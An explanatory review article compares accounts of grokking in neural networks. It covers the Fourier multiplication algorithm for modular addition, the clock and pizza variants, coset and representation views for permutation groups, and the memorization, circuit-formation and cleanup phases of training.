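# Competing accounts of grokking: Fourier structure, double descent and sparse solutions compared

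## What grokking is and what an explanation must cover

Grokking occurs when a neural network fits its training examples early, continues to answer new examples badly for a long time, and then learns to answer them correctly. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named it in *Grokking*, using a word from a Robert Heinlein novel that means to understand something completely. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, trace the behaviour to earlier work by Blanc and colleagues in 2020, but the 2022 experiments showed it in an extreme form, and anyone with a single graphics card could repeat them.

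The networks in those experiments learned operation tables. Each network trained on some of the equations a ∘ b = c for an operation on two numbers, and was then tested on the rest. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. In the best-known run, the operation was division modulo 97, where x/y is the number whose product with y leaves remainder x when divided by 97 (1/2 = 49, because 2 × 49 = 98). A small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, trained on half of the 9,312 equations. It had about 400,000 adjustable parameters, far more than it had training examples. Within 1,000 training steps, it answered almost all of the training equations correctly. It showed very little sign of generalizing to the other half until about step 100,000, and its accuracy on that half came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000.

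Explanations have multiplied since, and part of the disagreement among them arises because they answer different questions.

### The vocabulary of training

A neural network turns an input into an output by way of many adjustable numbers, its weights. Researchers split their examples into a training set, which they use to adjust the weights, and a test set, which they hold back to find out whether the network generalizes, meaning that it gets inputs right that it never trained on. (Many papers write "validation set" for the held-back part.)

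On most of the tasks discussed here, the network has to pick one answer from a list. It gives each answer a score, called a logit, and predicts the answer with the highest one. The margin is the correct answer's logit minus the highest wrong answer's logit, so a prediction is right exactly when its margin is above zero. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right. Loss is a finer measure of how far the outputs are from the ideal ones. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for such tasks, it can keep falling after every prediction is right because the margins widen. A network with perfect training accuracy can still change because loss, not accuracy, guides training, as Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) stress in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*.

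Gradient descent is the procedure that adjusts the weights. At each step it works out how the training loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Weight decay adds a steady shrinkage. In the plain form that Xu and colleagues analyse, one step reads

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ) − ηλθ,

where θ stands for all the weights together, L for the training loss, η for the learning rate (the size of the step) and λ for the strength of the decay. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the last term takes a thousandth off every weight at every step. Weights that do nothing for the loss fade away, and training drifts toward solutions of small norm, the norm being the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Most grokking experiments use Adam or AdamW, variants of gradient descent that rescale the step separately for each weight; AdamW includes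 weight decay.

The weights between two layers of a network form a matrix, which stretches some directions of its input more than others. The stretching factors are called singular values, and the rank of the matrix is the number of them that are not zero. In a trained network hardly any singular value is exactly zero, so researchers often use a smooth count called the effective rank. It is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after they are divided by their sum. If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is k. If only two are nonzero and their ratio is nine to one, it is about 1.4.

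### Why the result was surprising

Engineers tend to stop training once a network begins to memorize, so they would ordinarily have missed grokking. Quanta Magazine (2024) reports that the OpenAI team trained far past that point only by accident. In the division run, the loss on the held-back equations rose between about step 100 and about step 100,000 before it fell, and such a rise normally means that overfitting is getting worse. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) find it puzzling that the network moves from overfitting to the correct rule even though it receives no further evidence to distinguish the two.

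Power and colleagues also found that, within a range of training set sizes, reducing the data lengthened the time to reach 100% accuracy but did not lower final accuracy, as it usually would. For one task, composing permutations of five objects, they trained on 25 to 30% of the table. Around there, removing a further 1% of the data raised the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%, while the time to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With larger training sets, the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing mostly disappeared. Grokking therefore occurs at intermediate training set sizes, where there is enough data to determine the rule but not so much that the network learns it without a delay.

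The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reserves the word "grokking" for this separation of time scales and warns against using it for every late improvement in a test curve. That seems right, and it also helps to distinguish how late the improvement comes from how sudden it is. An abrupt jump in test accuracy can come from a gradual change. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) explains that margins on test examples can grow smoothly, while the predicted answer changes only when a margin crosses zero. If many examples cross at about the same time, accuracy jumps. So an explanation of grokking must account for the long delay, but it may not need a special cause for the steep rise.

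Researchers use accuracy thresholds to measure the delay between memorization and generalization. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, define the memorization step as the first step at which training accuracy reaches 99%, and the grokking onset as the first at which test accuracy reaches 95%. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, use 99% for both, which makes the delay slightly longer for the same pair of curves.

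### Two test tasks

Most of the evidence comes from modular addition. The network sees a and b and must give (a + b) mod p, the remainder that the sum leaves on division by p. With p = 97, a = 60 and b = 50, the sum is 110 and the answer is 13. It is the arithmetic of a clock face with p hours. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used p = 113, which gives 12,769 pairs, and trained on 30% of them. Delays differ a good deal from one set-up to the next:

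| Experiment | Task | Share used for training | Training set fitted | High test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues | division mod 97 | 50% | under 1,000 steps | near 1,000,000 steps |
| Nanda and colleagues | addition mod 113 | 30% | early | about 10,000 steps |
| Mehendale and Chopra, transformer | addition mod 97 | 30% | within 250 steps | 6,500 to 21,000 steps |
| Manir and Rupa, first run | addition mod 97 | 20% | 1,000 steps | 33,000 steps |

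The delay also varies between runs of the same set-up. Manir and Rupa trained their two-layer network from five random starting points. Four runs generalized after delays of 20,000 to 210,000 steps, and one did not generalize within 400,000 steps, so a single pair of curves is weak evidence of how long grokking takes.

Test accuracy during the waiting period can be well above chance, though it is often described as "near chance". Guessing on addition mod 97 would give about 1% accuracy, but the test accuracy that Manir and Rupa call near chance is 19.9%. Merrill and colleagues saw the same effect and suggested that it occurs because a + b equals b + a, so a network that has memorized 50 + 60 can also answer 60 + 50. In their addition runs, test accuracy before grokking matched the share of test pairs whose mirror image was in the training set. On division, where order matters, it was near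 zero. This explanation closely fits Manir and Rupa's 19.9%. A fifth of all pairs were in their training set, so about a fifth of the test pairs had their mirror image there, and their network added the codes for a and b together before doing anything else, so it could not distinguish the two orders. A network in the waiting period can therefore generalize to swapped pairs before it has learned to add.

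The other standard task is sparse parity. The input is a string of n numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the numbers at k fixed positions, which the network has to learn. For example, if n = 5 and the hidden positions are the first, third and fourth, the answer for the string (+1, −1, −1, −1, +1) is (+1)(−1)(−1) = +1. The second and fifth entries are irrelevant. Merrill and colleagues used n = 40, k = 3 and 1,000 training examples. There are only two possible answers, so chance accuracy is 50%.

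With 40 positions there are 9,880 possible triples, and each example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so 1,000 examples are in principle far more than enough to identify the right triple. The search is hard because, as Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, a guess with two of the three positions right agrees with the true answer exactly half the time, no better than a guess with none right. The accuracy of a wrong guess therefore doesn't show whether it is close. In their main experiments they trained networks on fresh examples at every step, which left nothing to memorize. For most network designs the error still stayed flat for a long time and then dropped fast, so a long plateau does not by itself show that a network is memorizing. They saw grokking proper, with its gap between training and test accuracy, when they trained on small samples.

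### Three questions

An explanation of grokking must identify the generalizing solution, meaning the computation the weights carry out once the network answers new inputs correctly. It must also explain why training ends at that solution, when a memorized table fits the training set just as well, and why the network reaches it only long after fitting the training set. Accounts of grokking often don't separate these questions, though answering one can leave the others unanswered.

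The same task does not always produce the delay. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, trained small networks on addition across a grid of learning rates and weight decay strengths. Depending on the settings, a network generalized promptly, generalized late, memorized without ever generalizing, or failed even to memorize. Prompt and late networks probably arrive at the same kind of solution. If so, even a complete description of that solution cannot explain how long it took to form. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier work, which it says shows which structures trained networks contain but not why they take so long to appear.

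Why a network generalizes and why it does so late are also separate questions. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) built a toy model from two fixed lookup tables that were both correct on the training set. On the test set, one was correct and the other was confidently wrong. Gradient descent could only adjust how strongly each table contributed to the output. When the generalizing table needed less weight norm for the same logits but was slower to learn, the model grokked. When it needed more weight norm than the other table, test loss never fell. When both tables could grow at the same speed, test loss fell along with training loss, without a delay. In this model, the weight norm each table needed determined which one dominated, and their relative learning speeds determined whether generalization was delayed. Because the tables were built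 in by hand, the simulation shows only that these ingredients are enough to produce grokking, not that real networks work this way.

Delayed generalization can be explained even in a model with hardly any solution to decipher. Xu and colleagues studied linear regression with weight decay, a model whose features never change. In their account, a proof of grokking must show that the training error becomes small early, that the test error stays large long afterwards, and that the test error eventually becomes small too. They proved all three for their model and showed that weak enough weight decay makes the delay arbitrarily long. How far the result applies to networks whose features do change is a separate question. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) cautions that learning a useful feature and reaching high test accuracy are distinct events, and that similar curves can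 have different causes.

Each of the main accounts mostly addresses one of these questions. The Fourier account, from Nanda and colleagues, is strongest on what the solution is. It holds that a trained network turns numbers into rotations of a circle and adds the angles. *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (Davies, Langosco and Krueger, 2023) mainly addresses lateness. It builds on double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again, and attributes the delay to patterns that generalize well but are slow to learn. The sparse account, from Merrill and colleagues, also addresses what the solution is, but describes it at the level of neurons, as a small subnetwork that comes to dominate the output. Rank accounts mainly address why training ends where it does. One of them, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026), follows singular values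 through training. These accounts explain the endpoint only if a pull toward low rank really drives generalization, which Mehendale and Chopra dispute. The kernel account, from Kumar and colleagues and Pracher and colleagues, is mostly about lateness. It holds that the network first fits its data with features that barely change, and only afterwards develops features that suit the task.

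## The Fourier account: the algorithm networks learn for modular addition

On a clock face, adding two numbers means adding two angles. Nanda and colleagues analyzed a small transformer that had grokked addition mod 113 and found that its weights add this way, using sines and cosines. They call the procedure Fourier multiplication, after the branch of mathematics that writes functions as sums of waves. Later researchers have found the same waves in many other networks, and have also found that networks combine them in more than one way. They disagree about how far the idea applies to other tasks.

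### The algorithm, worked through for p = 7

Each number a corresponds to a point on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is the frequency. Consecutive numbers are neighbours on the circle when k = 1 and two places apart when k = 2. Frequencies k and p − k give mirror images of the same circle, so an odd p has (p − 1)/2 different frequencies.

The network first replaces a by the pair cos(wa), sin(wa), and b by the pair cos(wb), sin(wb), for a few values of k. This needs no calculation, because a network of this kind starts from an embedding, a table with one list of adjustable numbers for each possible input. It then forms the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using the angle-addition identities from school trigonometry:

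cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

A full turn leaves an angle unchanged, so a + b and its remainder mod p land on the same point, and the network never has to divide. Finally, it scores each candidate answer c by

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder. For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the last layer can hold them as weights. The middle step is harder, because it multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, and a layer of weights on its own can only add.

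Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6. The sum is 9 and the answer is 2. At frequency 1, the number 3 sits at about 154° and has the coordinates (−0.90, 0.43), while 6 sits at about 309° and has the coordinates (0.62, −0.78). The identities give (−0.22, 0.97) for the sum, which is the point at 103° where 2 sits. The scores for the seven candidates are:

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
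| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

With one frequency, the correct answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answer scores 0.62. The closest wrong answers differ from one frequency to the next, and only the correct answer gets the top score from all three. Adding the three scores therefore raises the margin from 0.38 to 3.5.

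With larger p, a single frequency does much worse. At p = 113, frequency 14 gives a score of 0.998 to the answer 8 away from the correct one. Frequency 35 gives that same answer −0.990, so the two scores sum to nearly zero. Both frequencies score highly at a distance of 16, but frequency 52 is well below zero there. According to Nanda and colleagues, this is why networks use several frequencies. The wider margin between the correct answer and the others also lowers the cross-entropy loss, which training minimises.

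### Evidence from a trained transformer

Nanda and colleagues examined a one-layer transformer. Its embedding represented each number as a vector with 128 coordinates. Four attention heads mixed the vectors for a and b in proportions that depended on a and b. The result went to 512 hidden neurons, each of which took a weighted sum of its inputs and applied the ReLU activation, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. A last set of weights turned the neurons' outputs into 113 logits. The network trained on 30% of the pairs, with a weight decay of 1.

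A Fourier transform measures how strongly each frequency is present in a list of numbers. When the researchers took the transform of the embedding, only six of the 56 frequencies had any appreciable strength. The later layers made significant use of five of them, called the network's key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The matrix that maps neurons to logits could have had rank 113, but ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, reproduced it with an error below 0.55% of its norm, so its rank was effectively 10. Along each of those directions, the neurons' combined output followed cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)), which explained 93 to 98% of the variance. A weighted sum of five waves, cos(w(a + b − c)) at the key frequencies, explained 95% of the variance of the logits over all pairs and all candidates.

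The removal experiments are stronger evidence than the waves in the weights, which might be a by-product of some other computation. Deleting any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss sharply, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. Deleting everything except the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was noise. Keeping only the part of the neurons' output that lies along the ten directions halved the loss, while keeping only the remainder raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

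They traced the multiplication partly to the attention heads. In each head, the proportion of attention on a was close to one half plus a difference between a wave in a and the same wave in b. The head multiplies this proportion by the embedded numbers, which are also waves, so its output contains products of waves. Two heads worked this way at one frequency each, and the other two mainly amplified the embedding. Of the 512 hidden neurons, 433 were close to a quadratic expression in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing those neurons with their fitted formulas raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

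All these figures come from one training run. The researchers report broadly similar results for other depths, primes and training set sizes. Their explanation of individual neurons remained incomplete, because fitting a quadratic formula to a neuron's output does not explain how a unit that only adds its inputs and cuts off negative results produces that output.

### How neurons that only add can multiply

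He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, closed much of that gap for a simpler network with no attention. At each of its 512 hidden neurons, the network adds the weights for a to the weights for b and applies ReLU, then it adds up the results. They used p = 23 and mostly trained on all 529 pairs, which gives cleaner weights but rules out grokking because no pairs are left for testing. In a separate run with weight decay on 75% of the pairs, the network grokked, and its neurons moved toward the same pattern.

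In that pattern, each neuron uses one frequency, w. Its input weight for the number j is proportional to cos(wj + φ), and its output weight for the answer c is proportional to cos(wc + ψ). The phases φ and ψ, which shift the waves sideways, differ from neuron to neuron, but ψ is always twice φ.

The doubling follows from a short calculation, which is simplest if the neuron squares its input instead of applying ReLU. Its input is

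cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ).

Squaring a cosine doubles the angle inside it, so the squared input contains cos(w(a + b) + 2φ). The sum a + b now appears at the full frequency, and the phase has doubled along with it. After multiplication by the output weight cos(wc + 2φ), the neuron's contribution to the logit of c is proportional to

cos²(w(a − b)/2) · [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2 cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)].

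The first term in the brackets is the score from Fourier multiplication, and it does not depend on φ because the output phase is exactly 2φ. The other two terms are errors that do depend on the neuron's phase. If many neurons share a frequency and their phases are spread evenly around the circle, the errors cancel and the correct scores add up. With a squaring activation, three neurons with phases of 0°, 60° and 120° are enough. In the trained network, the phases within each frequency group were close to uniform and the neurons had nearly equal strength, so He and colleagues describe the result as a majority vote.

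ReLU works almost as well as squaring because ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of |x|. The x part cancels across evenly spread phases, and |x|, like x², takes the same value at x and −x. To test this, the researchers replaced ReLU with other activations after training. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x² or x⁴, but fell to about 4%, which is chance for 23 answers, with x or x³, which change sign with x.

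The factor cos²(w(a − b)/2) contains no phase, so it remains after the vote. When the network uses all frequencies equally, this factor produces false peaks at 2a and 2b, half as high as the peak at the correct answer. For 3 + 6 mod 7, the logits are, up to a common scale, 2.5 for the correct answer 2, 0.75 for 6 and 5 (the doubles of 3 and 6), and −1 for the rest. The prediction is still correct, and large enough weights can make it arbitrarily confident, but the logits are less clean than in the ideal algorithm.

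### Clock and pizza

A dependence on a − b also appeared in transformers. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention always weights a and b equally, training both on addition mod 59. Both networks placed the numbers on circles. The standard one then added angles as in Fourier multiplication, which the researchers call the clock algorithm. The other, whose fixed attention could not multiply the inputs, averaged the two points. This average lies inside the circle, on the line at half the summed angle. The plane therefore divides into slices that correspond to different answers, which is why the method is called "pizza".

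The neurons then have to double the half-angle. Absolute values can do this approximately, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and ReLU neurons can build absolute values easily. The resulting logit is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is the clock's score times a factor that shrinks as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. On a twelve-hour face, the pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both average to the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10, so a pizza at that frequency cannot distinguish them. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by running every possible input through the neurons, without explaining how the neurons achieve it. Its own proposal is that the neurons compute a numerical integral. That fits the evenly spread phases that He and colleagues later described, because a sum over many evenly spaced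 phases approximates an integral over the phase.

When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the equal-attention network's embedding, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits and the clock formula about 75%. Accuracy rose from 32.8% with that single circle to 91.4% with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The standard transformer reached 100% with three circles. The researchers also varied how much of the learned attention a network kept, and found that networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as attention grew stronger. Wider networks switched at higher levels of attention.

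They also found networks that fitted neither description. Of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect test accuracy, only 34% had circular embeddings, and with two to four layers the share was 6 to 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or on a three-dimensional curve. The criterion for a circular embedding was strict. Each of the embedding's four main directions had to be almost a pure wave, so a network that mixed two frequencies in one direction would fail. Clean circles are therefore far from universal, but the remaining networks may still use Fourier features.

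### How many frequencies, and is there a common scheme?

The transformer of Nanda and colleagues used five of its 56 possible frequencies, while the two-layer network of He and colleagues used all 11 that exist for p = 23. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found that this difference comes from the architecture. A network with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learns every frequency. Adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a few, though they do not know why.

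They did work out how few frequencies are enough. Suppose a network picks m frequencies at random for a modulus n and adds their cosines with equal weight, so that the correct answer scores m. With probability at least ρ, the correct answer then beats every wrong one by more than δm, provided that

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1].

For n = 113, six random frequencies give a margin above a tenth of the maximum score at least nine times in ten. Making n ten times larger adds only about two frequencies, because n enters through its logarithm. The numbers of frequencies in trained networks also followed a logarithmic curve closely, over moduli that ranged across several orders of magnitude and included both primes and composites. (A small number of frequencies also means weight matrices of low rank.)

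McCracken and colleagues argue that clock networks, pizza networks and plain networks all follow the same scheme, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets one find a number mod 91 from its remainders mod 7 and mod 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10, because no other number from 0 to 90 has both. A neuron can give similar partial information. With modulus 66 and frequency 11, for example, its wave repeats every six numbers, so its output depends only on the remainder mod 6. The numbers that share such a remainder form a coset. With the prime modulus 67, no wave repeats exactly, but a neuron of frequency 11 still responds most strongly to a set of numbers at roughly regular intervals, an "approximate coset". Each frequency narrows the answer down to such a set, and the correct answer is the only number in all of these sets.

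To test the idea, they trained networks with one to four layers and replaced the neurons with fitted waves. In plain networks, they could do this in every layer without losing accuracy. In transformers, simple waves in a and b were enough for the first layer, but later layers also needed waves in a + b. With modulus 66, where exact cosets exist, all the architectures favoured frequencies that produce them.

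This largely settles that clock and pizza networks rely on the same features, but not that they use the same algorithm at a finer level. Networks differ measurably in whether their logits shrink for opposite pairs, and the common scheme is too general to predict this difference. The two descriptions are still compatible accounts of what grokked networks have learned. Several frequencies jointly single out an answer, and the architecture influences how the network multiplies the waves.

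### Beyond addition: representations or cosets?

Addition mod p is a simple example of a group, a set of operations that can be done one after another and that each have an inverse. Another example is S5, the 120 ways of reordering five objects. Order matters in S5, since swapping two objects and then rotating all five generally gives a different result from rotating first and then swapping.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that Fourier multiplication is one instance of a method that works for every finite group. A representation assigns a matrix to each element of the group, so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. In this account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer c by multiplying the result by the matrix for the inverse of c and taking the trace, the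 sum of the diagonal entries. When c is correct, the three matrices multiply to the identity, which has the largest possible trace. For addition mod p, the matrices are rotations of the plane, each frequency is a separate representation, and the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the score derived above.

In a network trained on S5, two of the group's basic representations explained 84.8% of the variance of the logits, and removing the rest did not change the loss. Which representations a network learned, and in what order, varied with the random starting point. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that networks learn different solutions from the same family, and that examining one network is not enough to understand the others.

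In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. They trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, and in almost every neuron the input from each permutation was nearly constant on the cosets of some subgroup. For example, one type of neuron responds to whether a given object ends up in a given place. Each of the two permutations contributes a number, and the numbers cancel if and only if the product of the permutations puts the object there. Twenty-five such tests identify any permutation of five objects.

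They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the simple case of the sign, which records whether a reordering takes an even or an odd number of swaps. They also showed that the agreement between logits and traces does not establish whether the networks multiply matrices, because the number of cosets that the product ab shares with c rises and falls with the trace. Interventions on the S5 networks supported the cancellation. Reversing the sign of one permutation's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100%.

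One of Stander and colleagues' arguments against the representation account now looks weaker. Replacing ReLU with |x| lowered the loss, which they count as a strange property that the account does not predict. Since then, He and colleagues have seen the same improvement in addition networks, where the Fourier description fits well and explains it. The improvement alone is therefore not evidence against an account based on waves or representations.

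Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both earlier groups had missed. The matrices of a learned representation permute a small set of vectors (for S5, typically five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions), and the neurons' weights come from those vectors. Researchers who look for either representations or cosets will therefore find them.

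They also set a stricter test than earlier work did. A correct explanation should let a computer prove that the network is accurate without trying every input. With their explanation, a computer could prove at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the S5 networks, three times faster than by checking every input. The two older explanations, used alone, yielded no useful guarantee. More than half of the networks still lack such a guarantee, so the account is less complete for other groups than for modular addition.

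### Depth, architecture and activation

Manir and Rupa made the broadest recent comparison of training set-ups on addition mod 97. They took the Fourier transform of the embeddings of three grokked networks: a transformer and two plain networks, one with ReLU and one with GELU, a smoother alternative. The five strongest frequencies held 98.5% of the Fourier energy in the transformer, 75.6% in the ReLU network and 74.7% in the GELU network. If the energy were spread evenly, five frequencies would hold only about a tenth of it, so all three are sparse, though the plain networks are less so.

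The researchers suggest that attention promotes sparsity. It may, but the transformer was also trained with a different optimizer and much stronger weight decay, and each figure comes from one run. The Fourier comparison did not vary depth, so it provides no evidence that shallow and deep networks learn equally sparse embeddings. McCracken and colleagues' broader tests are better evidence on that point.

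Training settings mattered as much as network design for whether and how fast networks grokked. In one experiment, none of five four-layer networks generalized within 400,000 steps, while three of five eight-layer networks did, using shortcut connections and normalization between layers. Manir and Rupa conclude that depth requires stabilization. But in another of their experiments, with a wider network, a higher learning rate and weaker weight decay, all five four-layer GELU networks generalized without shortcut connections or normalization. Four layers alone therefore don't explain the earlier failure, which depended on the combination of settings.

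In one comparison, plain networks and transformers had similar mean delays of 45,600 and 50,800 steps. After the researchers tuned the weight decay of each, the means were 26,800 and 50,800, but the transformers' delays varied so much that five runs barely distinguish the two. The activation function had a clearer effect. In the settings where every four-layer GELU network generalized, every ReLU network did too, but the ReLU networks took over four times as long on average. In the Fourier comparison, the ReLU network's delay was also longer, at 80,000 steps against the GELU network's 26,000, although their final embeddings were almost equally sparse.

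## The Fourier account: why generalization comes late

Networks with similar final embeddings can take very different times to generalize. Nanda et al. tracked the algorithm through training and found that it forms gradually while test accuracy is still poor, and that accuracy jumps only later, when weight decay removes what remains of the memorized solution. He et al. have since derived equations for how the waves first emerge in a simpler network. Neither group can calculate in advance when a given network will grok.

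### Restricted and excluded loss

During the plateau, the ordinary loss doesn't show how much of the network's output comes from memorized answers and how much from waves. Nanda and colleagues separated the two by editing the logits. For each candidate answer, the logits over all 113 × 113 input pairs form a table, and a two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites it as a sum of 12,769 components. The finished algorithm needs only 21 of them, a constant plus four products of sines and cosines for each of the five key frequencies.

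Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything except the key frequencies. When it is low, the Fourier part of the network can do the task alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after deleting only the key frequencies. The researchers expected this deletion to disable the Fourier algorithm but hardly harm a memorized table, which would be spread over all the components. Excluded loss therefore rises as the network comes to depend on the algorithm for its answers on the training examples.

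They also tracked the sum of the squared weights and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. A high Gini coefficient here means that a few frequencies hold most of the strength in the embedding and output weights.

### Memorization, circuit formation and cleanup

The measures divide the main training run into three phases:

| Measure | Memorization (steps 0 to 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
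|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | falls | flat | stays low |
| Test loss | high | high and flat | drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Gini coefficient | nearly flat | rises slowly | rises sharply |

During memorization, excluded loss falls along with training loss, so the network is fitting its examples without the key frequencies. During circuit formation, training loss hardly changes while excluded loss rises, so the network is gradually replacing one way of producing the training answers with another. The squared weights shrink throughout this phase, so Nanda and colleagues infer that weight decay probably drives the replacement. The weights shrink even faster during cleanup, when test loss finally drops.

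Four more runs from other random starting points went through the same phases. All five finished memorizing by about step 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup came at different times. The differences in speed between runs must therefore arise mainly after memorization.

### Why accuracy jumps after the circuit exists

Late in the plateau, the network contains both a memorized solution and a Fourier solution, and its logits are roughly the sum of their outputs. On a test pair, the Fourier part gives the correct answer the highest score. The memorized part was fitted only to the training pairs, so it adds irregular scores that can favour any answer. The prediction is right only if the Fourier part's margin for the correct answer is larger than this noise.

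One of the editing experiments supports this explanation. When the researchers kept only the key frequencies in the logits of partly trained networks, accuracy improved before the unedited networks had grokked. The circuit could already generalize, but the rest of the logits, which came from memorization, obscured its output.

Once the circuit fits the training set by itself, the memorized weights do little to lower the loss, and weight decay keeps shrinking them. The noise fades while the Fourier margins grow, so many test margins can cross zero at about the same time.

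### Why the circuit is slow to form

This leaves the question of why circuit formation takes 8,000 steps. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022), an early write-up of the project, suggests that memorizing is easy to begin because, unlike forming a circuit, it doesn't need several parts to work together. The waves in the embedding and the later layers that multiply them are of little use without each other. The gradient on each part is weak at first and strengthens as the other parts improve, so growth accelerates.

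If that is right, sudden improvement should also occur when there is nothing to gain from memorizing. Nanda and Lieberum trained a network on 95% of the pairs for addition mod 113, and its training and test loss dropped abruptly together. They saw similar drops in other small tasks with plentiful data, and could produce grokking in those tasks by adding weight decay and restricting the data. For five-digit addition, they produced it by training on 700 of the about ten billion possible pairs.

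The amount of training data matters because memorizing each extra example requires larger weights, while the general algorithm needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. Grokking occurs when the algorithm needs only slightly smaller weights than memorization to reach the same training loss. At p = 113, Nanda and colleagues found grokking when they trained on 30 to 50% of the pairs. With 60% or more, the network generalized at once, and with 10 or 20% it had not generalized after 40,000 steps.

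Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out a gap in this explanation in a comment on the write-up. Strengthening a weak circuit adds weight, which weight decay opposes, and cutting the memorized weights before the circuit is ready should raise the training loss, so it is unclear why training strengthens the circuit at all. Nanda replied that training probably strengthens the circuit and cuts the memorized weights at the same time, which fits the smooth rise of excluded loss, but that he had not looked closely enough to be confident. He also conceded that it is hard to tell whether the circuit grows from a fragment present at the random start or from one that forms by chance within the first few hundred steps. The smooth rise is evidence against an older suggestion that the network changes at random until it reaches the complete solution.

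### How one frequency takes over a neuron

For a two-layer network, He and colleagues express this mutual reinforcement as equations. A neuron's random starting weights contain every frequency. At a given frequency, let α be the size of the wave in its input weights and β the size of the wave in its output weights. In a finished network the output phase ψ is twice the input phase φ, so the mismatch D = 2φ − ψ measures how far the neuron is from that pattern. While all the weights are small, training follows approximately

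dα/dt = 2p · αβ · cos D

dβ/dt = p · α² · cos D

dD/dt = −p · (4β − α²/β) · sin D.

These equations are simple because a network with tiny weights gives every answer nearly the same probability. To a good approximation, each frequency in each neuron then develops independently of the others. The input and output waves each grow at a rate that depends on the other. Both grow fastest when the phases match, and shrink when the mismatch exceeds 90°. If the two waves start at equal size, the mismatch moves toward zero under the third equation, and does so faster as the waves grow.

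A frequency's small initial advantage over another becomes a large one. If two frequencies have matching phases and α = √2 · β, a ratio that the equations preserve, the size β of each output wave obeys dβ/dt = 2pβ², so doubling the size quadruples the growth rate. If one wave starts 20% larger than the other, then by the time it has grown tenfold, the other has grown fourfold, and when it has grown a hundredfold, the other has grown less than sixfold.

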